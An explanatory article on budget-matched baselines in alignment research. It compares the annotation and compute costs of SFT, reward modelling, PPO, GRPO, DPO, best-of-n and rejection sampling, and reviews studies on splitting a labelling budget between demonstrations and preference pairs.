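# Budget-matched baselines in alignment research

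## The methods being compared and what a baseline is for

In machine learning, a baseline is the simpler or older method against which researchers measure a new one. Alignment research, the work of getting AI models to behave as people intend, produces many new training methods, and the papers that introduce them usually report that the new method beats a baseline. A budget-matched baseline gets the same budget as the new method. The budget covers everything a method uses: annotation (labels or example answers, from people or other models), training data, computing during training, computing to produce each answer after training, tuning runs (trials with different settings) and researchers' time. Researchers can equalize one or several of these, so they have to state which ones when they call a comparison equal-budget.

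In an invented example, a team trains a language model with an established method, and the model scores 61 points on a benchmark. The team used 10,000 human labels, sampled 4 answers per question during training and tried 2 settings. It then trains the same starting model with its own method and gets 65 points. This time it used 25,000 labels, sampled 16 answers per question and tried 20 settings. In the abstract, the team reports a four-point gain from the new method.

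Four things changed between the two runs: the idea, the labels, the sampling and the tuning. If their effects simply add up, then

$$\text{idea} + \text{labels} + \text{sampling} + \text{tuning} + \text{noise} = 4,$$

which is one equation with five unknowns. The extra labels might account for all four points. The idea might even cost two points while the rest brings six. Each of the four factors can take its old or its new value, which makes 16 possible runs, and the team has shown two of them. A run of the old method with 25,000 labels would already narrow things down. Which extra runs are worth paying for depends on what each method consumes.

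### From base model to reward model

All the methods start from a base model, a network that has learned from large amounts of web text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights, while Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. The main resource needed to train a base model is compute. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, training the base model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), compared with 147,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Later models use far more compute for the follow-up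 training. Two methods that start from the same base model share the compute used to train it, so most comparisons can leave it out.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to follow instructions by continuing the same next-token training on demonstrations, which are prompts with example answers. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the error that training reduces, so the model learns to reply to prompts rather than imitate them. The main expense is writing good answers. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people. The 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, mostly written by other models, so its annotation cost was largely the cost of computing.

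A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The label is relative, so both answers may be wrong and the preferred one merely less so. Someone has to sample the answers first, but when people supply the labels, those are usually the main cost. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract with a labelling company.

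A reward model turns the labels into a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

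If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The method takes preference pairs as input and produces a scoring program, and annotation is again the main expense.

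For mathematics and code, a team can often use a verifier instead of a reward model. A verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, then returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the model. The usual objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

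where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the answers of the two have drifted apart. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Without it, training can drift towards answers that score well and that people dislike.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) pursues this objective in a loop. The model writes answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A value network, which is another copy of the model, predicts at each token what the final score will be. The update makes the tokens more likely if the score beats the prediction and less likely if it falls short. PPO also limits the size of the update by giving a token no further push from the batch once its probability has moved past a set fraction in the intended direction.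 The updated model then writes new answers.

PPO takes prompts, a starting model and a reward model, and produces an updated model. Its largest resource requirement is training compute, because the model has to generate fresh text throughout training and the value network needs its own memory and training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Answer $i$ gets the weight

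$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a verifier finds 2 of 8 answers correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the group gives no reward signal, even though sampling it took just as much compute. GRPO takes the same inputs as PPO, often with a verifier in place of the reward model. It uses less memory than PPO, but teams often run it with many more rollouts per prompt, so sampling accounts for much of the compute.

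### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. They start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

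which is the starting model's probability, scaled up where the reward is high and divided by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and too expensive to estimate. But the equation also works backwards and gives the reward in terms of the model: $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is the DPO loss:

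$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The term $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer $y$. The loss falls as the preferred answer $y_w$ gains likelihood relative to the dispreferred answer $y_l$. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order contribute most to the update. Because the loss depends only on the gap between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$, $y_w$ can become less likely as long as $y_l$ does so faster.

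$\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the book that the model barely moves when $\beta$ is large, and is free to move and can overshoot when it is small. To see why, suppose training has opened a gap of 10 between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives the observed label a probability of 73%, and the pair keeps changing the model. At $\beta=0.5$, the probability is above 99%, and the pair has almost no further effect.

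Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a starting model on preference pairs. Training resembles SFT with a second, frozen model alongside, so the labels are usually the largest expense. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reusing public preference datasets where possible. A team that does so pays nothing for labels that somebody else bought, so anyone comparing costs has to decide whether to count them.

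### Best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Best-of-n does not train the model. For each question, the model writes n answers, a picker (a reward model or verifier) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes extra compute for every question, so a best-of-16 system writes sixteen answers each time for as long as it is in use. Lambert describes best-of-n as a frequent baseline for trained models. Researchers can even compute its KL divergence from the starting model, as they can for a trained model. Liu and colleagues point out that having more answers to choose from makes it easier to find one that exploits the picker's errors.

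Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which Lambert simply calls rejection sampling, begins with the same generate-and-score step, but before deployment. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each training prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the team runs SFT on the best ones. The team can select the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, the first method gives one training example for every prompt, whereas the five best answers overall include two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Sampling uses most of the compute but happens only once, and the fine-tuned model then needs to generate only one answer per question.

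### How researchers score the results

For open-ended tasks the usual measure is the win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge, either a person or another language model, says which answer is better. Liu and colleagues give the formal version for models $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

The win rate is the probability that the judge prefers the first model's answer, averaged over prompts and over the answers each model might give. A value of 50% means that the two models are level. The win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, so 60% against a weak model is not equivalent to 60% against a strong one. Human judges remain the standard but are slow and expensive. Model judges are cheap but biased: Lambert notes that they favor long answers and answers that resemble their own. If the same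 reward model both selects answers and judges them, any error that helped an answer get selected will help it again in the evaluation.

Where a verifier exists, the score is accuracy, the share of questions with a correct final answer. This is, for the most part, more objective, but the verifier has to find the answer before checking it. If it looks for the result inside a box and the model writes "The answer is 12", a correct solution can count as wrong. A method may therefore raise its score by teaching the model the expected format.

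Both kinds of score are noisy. Lambert reports from work on Olmo 3, an open model, that most evaluations of this type have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stays the same. At 1.5 points, the difference between two single evaluations has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the four-point gain in the invented example is less than two standard deviations from zero. Retraining with a different random seed adds more variation.

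### What a baseline and an ablation isolate

A baseline run stands in for what would have happened without the new method, but only if it had everything else the new run had, including a fair chance at good settings. DPO's early history shows how easily a baseline can fail this condition. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but by Lambert's account, notable models trained with DPO followed only that autumn, once people had found that it needs a surprisingly low learning rate (the size of each training step). If someone had used DPO as a baseline that summer with an ordinary learning rate, the result would have reflected the learning rate more than the method.

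In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of the new method, leave the rest alone and measure how much of the gain remains. Removing a component often also removes the compute or data that came with it. If researchers drop the sampling step from RFT, for example, the score may fall because the model now trains on fewer examples. Lambert proposes a better control as an exercise for readers. One run trains on the answers that the reward model ranked highest, and the other trains on the same number of answers picked at random from the same pool, with the same fine-tuning. If the first run does no better, the reward model contributed nothing useful on those problems.

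That random-selection control tests whether the new idea produces the gain, but not whether anyone should use RFT. A buyer with a fixed budget might have got a larger gain by spending the sampling money on demonstrations instead.

To find the cause of a gain, researchers hold everything equal except the idea being tested. To advise a buyer, they hold only the total budget equal and divide it in the way that suits each method. Suppose one model is trained with PPO and another with DPO on the same 50,000 preference pairs. This comparison can show what a separate reward model and fresh sampling add. But the PPO run will normally have used more compute, and a buyer who chose DPO could spend the difference on more labels, so a fair comparison for the buyer would give DPO more than 50,000 pairs.

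The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose further runs in the invented example showed that the whole gain came from sampling 16 answers instead of 4. The new idea would then not explain the gain. The package might still be a good choice for a team with idle processors and no money for annotators, though that team could just as well run the old method with 16 answers.

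## How to count the cost of an alignment method

Some methods mainly use annotators and others mainly use processors, so comparing their whole budgets takes a common unit, usually money. The cost of a method is then

$$\text{cost}=\underbrace{n\,p}_{\text{labels}}+\underbrace{T}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{S}_{\text{sampling and scoring}}+\underbrace{(R-1)(T+S)}_{\text{tuning runs}}+\underbrace{A\,c}_{\text{extra compute in use}}$$

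where $n$ is the number of labels and $p$ the price of one. $T$ is the cost of the training compute for the final run, $S$ is the cost of generating and scoring answers for it, and $R$ is the number of runs including the final one. $A$ is the number of answers served to users, and $c$ is the extra compute for each.

Tuning hyperparameters multiplies the training compute but not the number of labels, because every trial can reuse the same dataset. The cost of extra inference is zero for a trained model that writes one answer of ordinary length. It is positive for best-of-n and for a trained model whose answers have become longer. Including researchers' time would add their hours multiplied by their hourly wages.

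### Operations per token

Compute estimates start from the number of additions and multiplications. A forward pass, which runs text through the model to get its predictions, takes about 2P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about 4P, so training takes about 6P per token. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, credits the forward-pass estimate to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). For models that send each token through only part of the network, P covers only the parameters in use, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Training on the same dataset a second time doubles the total.

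For a model with 8 billion parameters and 10,000 items with 500-token answers, SFT trains on 5 million tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 8 billion × 5 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A reward model of the same size reads both answers in each of 10,000 pairs, so it needs twice as many operations. DPO also trains on both answers, but it runs the frozen starting model over them too, which raises the total to 8 operations per parameter per token.

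In GRPO, each rollout token takes 2P FLOPs to generate, 2P for the frozen model's forward pass and 6P for the update. Published counts vary with the set-up. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 8P per token, with no forward pass through a frozen model, while *sGPO* allows up to 12P to cover software overhead.

| Method | Operations per token | Tokens | Total operations |
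|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6P | 5 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Reward model | 6P | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| DPO | 8P | 10 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| PPO, 1 rollout per prompt | 18P | 5 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| RFT, best of 10 answers | 4P to sample and score, 6P to train | 50 million and 5 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt | 10P | 40 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The figure in the PPO row is for a value network and reward model that also have 8 billion parameters, with one update pass over each batch of rollouts. It excludes the training of the reward model. PPO can make several passes, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes in its cost formula, and four would triple the figure. Best-of-16 with a picker of the same size needs no training of the model but adds about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per question, so a thousand questions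 use roughly as much compute as the SFT run.

These counts cover only answer tokens. The model also processes the prompts, and if prompts are as long as answers, the figures for SFT, the reward model and DPO double. The counts also assume that training changes every parameter. Many of the studies cited here use LoRA, which saves part of the backward pass by freezing the model and training small added matrices.

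The number of operations is also a poor guide to running time when a model is generating text. In training, the processor handles all tokens of an answer at once, but in generation it produces them one at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each, so it spends much of its time waiting. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations and 5.71 hours for a GRPO run on a model with 3.09 billion parameters. That is about 21 trillion operations per second, while manufacturers rate a single modern data-centre processor at hundreds of trillions.

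The estimate is more accurate for training without sampling. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates from observed runtimes that three passes took 11.0 hours with SFT and 32.6 hours with DPO on one Nvidia H100 processor. If both runs covered the same number of items, DPO took 3.0 times as long per item, close to the 2.7 in the table.

### What labels and compute cost

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to annotate school mathematics problems, which cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label at February 2025 prices. Human labels cost a few hundred times as much by the figures the paper cites, which are $0.50 to $1 per demonstration (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) and $0.67 per preference label (Lee and colleagues, 2024).

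More recent prices depend heavily on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people judged TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 a label, and GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. Prices also depend on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the price per example at no more than about $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example with three annotations, so GPT-5.2 Pro, the most expensive model, saved little.

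The labelling procedure can change the price by a similar factor. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, built a set of 105,000 AI-labelled preference pairs for $1,068, or $0.0102 a pair. Writing the conversations cost less than $16. The rest went on judging, because the judge model voted 32 times on every pair. Judging each pair only once would have cost about $0.0003 a pair.

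Banerjee and colleagues price each human pair at $1.30, based on a crowdworking bill of at least $60,000 that Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. They call this a replication cost, meaning what a team would plausibly pay to commission such data, regardless of what the original buyer paid. A comparison can also account for free public datasets by charging every method this price.

Compute prices also vary by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An hour on the newer B200 cost $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

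### When compute costs more than labels

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, converted measured runtimes into dollars. Training compute cost from $0.00002 per example, for SFT on a model with 1 billion parameters, to $0.0003, for DPO on one with 8 billion. Human labels cost $0.50 to $1, three to five orders of magnitude more, so the team measured the budget in labels alone. Raghavendra and colleagues had made the same decision a year earlier. Their fine-tuning took about one processor-hour, at $1.75, for 10,000 examples. That is $0.000175 per example, although their paper reports $0.00001.

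For a project with human labels and a few training runs, the simplification is sound. But these prices give a different result when the labels come from a model. Suppose a team trains an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 pairs and tries 20 settings, each with a full run:

| Item | Human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 preference labels | $6,700 | $11 |
| Final run | $3 | $3 |
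| 19 tuning runs | $57 | $57 |
| Total | $6,760 | $71 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 0.9% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues consider AI labels at $0.001 each and note that compute still costs less. This is true for one run, but by the fourth full DPO run on the 8-billion-parameter model, total compute costs more than the labels. They acknowledge in their limitations that the budget leaves out training compute and the cost of experimental search. Search can be expensive. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 processor-hours for all their experiments, which cost more than their two AI-labelled datasets combined at any rental price above $0.33 an hour.

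Larger models also raise compute's share of the cost, since compute grows with P while the price of a label stays the same. If its cost scales in proportion, DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $0.0026 per pair, which is more than twice the price of a GPT-4o label but only about 1/250 the price of a human one. So model size alone does not overturn the rule for human labels. However, the studies behind the rule used small models. Raghavendra and colleagues stayed below 10 billion parameters, partly to ignore the cost of fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues went up to 14 billion.

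In long online reinforcement learning, compute can cost more than annotation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 processor-hours on about 53,000 mathematics problems. At the H100 transaction price, this would cost $274,000, or about $5 per problem. The study used GB200 hardware, and at the price of the related B200 the run would cost about $950,000, or $18 per problem. Annotation would be the larger expense only if each problem and its solution cost more than that. The run reused the same problems, so the compute bill kept growing after the annotation was complete.

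### Equalizing one resource

Many papers equalize one quantity that is easy to count, such as training examples or rollouts, but that quantity may be a poor guide to the rest of the budget. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* includes an evolution strategy among its methods. This strategy makes slightly altered copies of a model, scores their answers and moves the model towards the alterations that did well. It needs no backward pass, so it uses 2P operations per token, compared with 10P for GRPO. Its runs drew 90,000 rollouts to GRPO's 19,200, yet GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations. If both had drawn the same number of rollouts, with lengths unchanged, GRPO would have used about six times as much compute.

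Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, compared their method with a baseline twice, once with equal text and once with equal compute. In RLP, the model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next token of a text, and the reward is how much more probable the reasoning made the actual next token. The baseline is ordinary next-token training on the same kind of text. RLP reads little text but writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each document, so the two methods can be matched on text or on compute but not on both. The evidence comes from mathematics and science benchmarks and from a late stage of pretraining rather than from alignment training, but the same problem arises in both kinds of training.

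The starting model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 34.19. RLP raised this to 43.36 using 170 million tokens of text. Ordinary training on the same tokens reached 35.01, 8.4 points below RLP. A second baseline, trained on 6 billion tokens to match RLP's compute by the paper's estimate, reached 38.04. Matching compute therefore cuts RLP's lead by over a third, to 5.3 points. This smaller lead is better evidence for the method than the 8.4-point lead, particularly because the second baseline trained on 35 times as much text as RLP.

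Hatamizadeh and colleagues matched the budgets only approximately, adding the tokens processed in rollouts to the input tokens and counting each as one token of ordinary training. But a rollout token that the model both generates and trains on takes at least 8P FLOPs, compared with 6P for an ordinary one. If their token count is right, the baseline should have had closer to 8 billion tokens than 6 billion. Its score rose by about 0.6 points per doubling between 170 million and 6 billion tokens. At that rate, the missing tokens would add about a quarter of a point, which would leave most of the lead intact.

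The labels are easy to mix up. In the same paper's main results, RLP leads ordinary training by 17% in relative terms. The baseline had the same number of input tokens but not the same compute, yet the description of the experiment calls the comparison compute-equivalent.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT, an earlier method that applies reinforcement learning to pretraining text. RLP led by 1.7 points with equal input tokens and by about 7 points in a comparison they call FLOP-matched, meaning equal in operations. The two comparisons used different datasets, so the larger lead may not be due to matching compute. For the FLOP-matched comparison, they matched the number of tokens that received a reward, which is again only a stand-in for operations.

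"Matched budget" can also cover several comparisons that each match something different. The abstract of *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) reports that the new method beats reinforcement learning "at matched budget" by 27.8 points on average. The method leaves the base model unchanged and assembles a program from small fine-tuned models and fixed routines. Its baselines are published models that other teams trained. One group had roughly as much training data but fewer parameters. The other baseline, INTELLECT-3, was matched on parameters, with 106 billion in total against about 57 billion for Bhat's method, but had around a hundred times as much task-specific data. Bhat acknowledges that no single baseline matched on both. The baselines also weren't matched on training compute and started from different base models, so the 27.8 points cannot isolate the effect of the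 method.

### One budget or a curve of budgets

Even a comparison at equal total cost applies only to the budget tested. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal amounts on human-labelled and AI-labelled preference pairs at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human-labelled pairs only. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO, and used another model to judge the answers against reference answers.

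On helpfulness, AI-labelled data matched or beat every human source at every shared budget. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. The gains from AI labels came early and then stopped, and Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level. With $13,000 of data from the best human source, two of the three models beat their best result with AI labels at any budget, though on summarization the human data never caught up. A team with $400 and a team with $13,000 could therefore reach opposite conclusions on helpfulness from equally careful experiments.

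This design has a gap because nobody trained on $13,000 of AI-labelled pairs. The flat curves make it unlikely that more pairs of the same kind would have helped, but a team with that much money could also buy a better generator or judge. The price of human labelling is also an estimate, though varying it from $1.00 to $1.60 did not change the pattern.

Measuring at only one budget can give the wrong sign for an effect. On summarization, the untrained Qwen-2.5-7B had a win rate of 41%. Its win rate fell to 20% after training on $300 worth of human preference pairs, returned to 41% at about $7,800, and reached 53% at $15,600. An experiment at $300 alone would have suggested that human preference data harms the model. The better way to split a budget between demonstrations and preference labels can also change with the size of the budget.

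For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues describe the whole curve with a formula. If $x$ is the training compute, the share of problems that the model solves is

$$s(x)=s_0+(s_{\max}-s_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(x_{\text{mid}}/x)^{b}}.$$

The score starts at $s_0$ and approaches the ceiling $s_{\max}$. The model has made half of its eventual gain at $x_{\text{mid}}$, and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, two methods start at 0.20 with $b=1$. Method X has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain after 1,000 processor-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 4,000 to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours, X leads by 0.35 to 0.28. The curves cross at about 7,200 hours, and after 16,000, Y leads by 0.53 to 0.48. Researchers who stopped at 1,000 hours would wrongly report X as the better method, even if they gave both methods equal compute.

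Khatri and colleagues found that methods ahead at small budgets can fall behind at large ones. The curves also help explain what a change does. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other common adjustments, such as changes to loss averaging or problem order, mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A team that will train only briefly may still gain more from approaching the ceiling faster than from raising it.

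In one demanding test of their formula, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of the long run closely matched the results up to 100,000. But they usually had to leave out about the first 1,500 hours to get stable fits, and the whole study took more than 400,000 processor-hours, a scale at which few teams can trace a curve.

The choice of formula also affects predictions beyond the measured range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits reinforcement learning scores with both a curve that levels off and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fit the observed training well, so such data can show which method was ahead at the budgets tested, but any estimated ceiling depends partly on the choice of curve. The unit on the horizontal axis mattered less in that paper. Processor-hours per training step rose as the model's answers grew longer, yet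 curves over steps and curves over hours led to similar conclusions. That depends on both runs lengthening their answers in a similar way. If two methods produce answers of different lengths, their ranking could change when the axis changes from steps to hours.

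## Demonstrations against preference labels on the same annotation budget

A model trained with SFT and then DPO has used more annotation than the same model trained with SFT alone, because it was trained on preference pairs as well as demonstrations. In an equal-budget comparison, the money for preference pairs has to come out of the money for demonstrations, so the question is which mixture of the two gives the best model.

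### Five ways to split a budget

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs across four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics) and budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They gave SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget and DPO the rest. For instance, with 10,000 examples and a 25% SFT share, the model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with smaller models from the same families as a check.

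Within each task, the demonstrations and preference labels either all came from people or all came from models, so a difference between human and AI annotators could not favour either kind of data. No prompt appeared in both stages. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers against reference answers, and the other two tasks used standard benchmarks.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more data, mixtures of SFT examples and preference pairs did best, and a larger share of preference pairs generally helped as long as some SFT remained. The pattern was similar with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, in place of DPO. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share. On mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

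The budget in these results is a number of examples, so a demonstration and a preference label count as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues also redrew the curves for mathematics and instruction following at price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At 10:1, the money for 1,000 demonstrations buys 10,000 preference labels, and at 1:5 it buys 200. At most of these prices, it was still better to start with some SFT and spend more of the budget on preferences. Spending the larger share on demonstrations was better when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels, which they rarely are. At the prices the team found for human and AI annotation, a demonstration cost one to two times as much as a preference label.

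### Why DPO needs some demonstrations first

The split with no demonstrations was the exception to the trend towards preference data. DPO applied directly to a base model did little for the smaller models on any task. Larger models eventually improved on summarization and instruction following, but only modestly on mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this a cold-start problem. For Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 examples, moving less than a tenth of the budget to SFT fixed this and raised results on the mathematics benchmark by 15 to 20%. Adding SFT improved instruction following more gradually.

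The team read 50 of the model's math answers to find out why. The base model often replied with a bare number, even when the instructions asked for numbered steps. After DPO alone, it wrote something that looked like reasoning but rambled and did not keep to the format. In one published example, it repeated the same wrong line five times and never reached an answer. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 preference pairs, its answers followed the format and averaged 446 characters.

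DPO's pull towards the starting model is a plausible reason. A base model that rarely reasons in steps gives step-by-step answers a low probability, so learning them means moving far from that model. Lowering $\beta$ did improve the mathematics results slightly. A short round of SFT beforehand gives DPO a starting model that already writes in the right form.

The mathematics budget also omits the 1,000 demonstrations that the team used to fine-tune the Llama model from which it sampled answers for the preference pairs. A split with at least 1,000 demonstrations could have covered that step within its budget, but the DPO-only split had none. DPO alone therefore had some uncounted help from demonstrations and still did badly.

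Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 and dropped the split without SFT from their experiments on unequal prices because it consistently did worse than the others. Both studies trained models with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. Online reinforcement learning can behave differently, and Raghavendra and colleagues point to recent reasoning models that improved without SFT.

### How precisely a team has to choose

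Raghavendra and colleagues reported which splits did best. Wang and colleagues asked how much a team loses by choosing a different one. They call a split near-optimal if its score is within a set tolerance of the best score at that budget. If $P(r)$ is the score with a share $r$ of the budget going to SFT, the near-optimal region at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\Big\{\,r:\;P(r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(r')\Big\}.$$

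If the best split scores 60, a tolerance of 10% includes every split that scores at least 54. The region's width is its largest SFT share minus its smallest, so a region from 25% to 100% SFT has a width of 75%.

The team used the same four tasks and five splits, with models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families of up to 14 billion parameters. At budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples and 10% tolerance, the region covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits for most tasks. Results were similar when GRPO replaced DPO. Below 5,000 examples, the curves were noisy and the order of the splits changed from one budget to the next, so the threshold of 1,000 examples for SFT alone is best read as approximate.

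The region generally became wider as models grew. Wang and colleagues point out that part of this follows from the definition. With a 10% tolerance, a best score of 30 leaves 3 points of slack and a best score of 80 leaves 8, so a stronger model can have a wider region even if the gaps between its splits are the same in points. They reran the analysis with a margin in points, taken from the smallest model's best score. Most of the widening remained in the Qwen family. In the Llama family it shrank, and on mathematics it reversed, with only one split qualifying for the 8-billion-parameter model, however large the tolerance.

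Wang and colleagues found that good splits carry over from small models to large ones. They recommend training the smallest model in a family at all five splits with the full number of examples, then using the middle of its near-optimal region for the large model. In their existing runs, this choice met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

A wide region makes such a test easy to pass, since almost any choice will land inside it. The team therefore compared recommendations from the small model with a plain 50:50 split in three settings:

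| Setting | Tolerance | Small-model recommendation succeeds | 50:50 split succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The 50:50 guess does fairly well at 10% tolerance but usually fails at 5%. The search on the small model cost about $2.10, as much as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model. However, 50:50 is a weak baseline, and a fixed 25% SFT share, which Raghavendra and colleagues' results already favoured, would have been harder to beat at the same cost.

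### Whether a wide plateau allows a fourfold saving

The two studies' findings are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Most splits can score nearly as well as the best one on a fixed budget, even if a better split reaches the same score with a quarter of the data. This is possible because, when extra data adds little, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in data.

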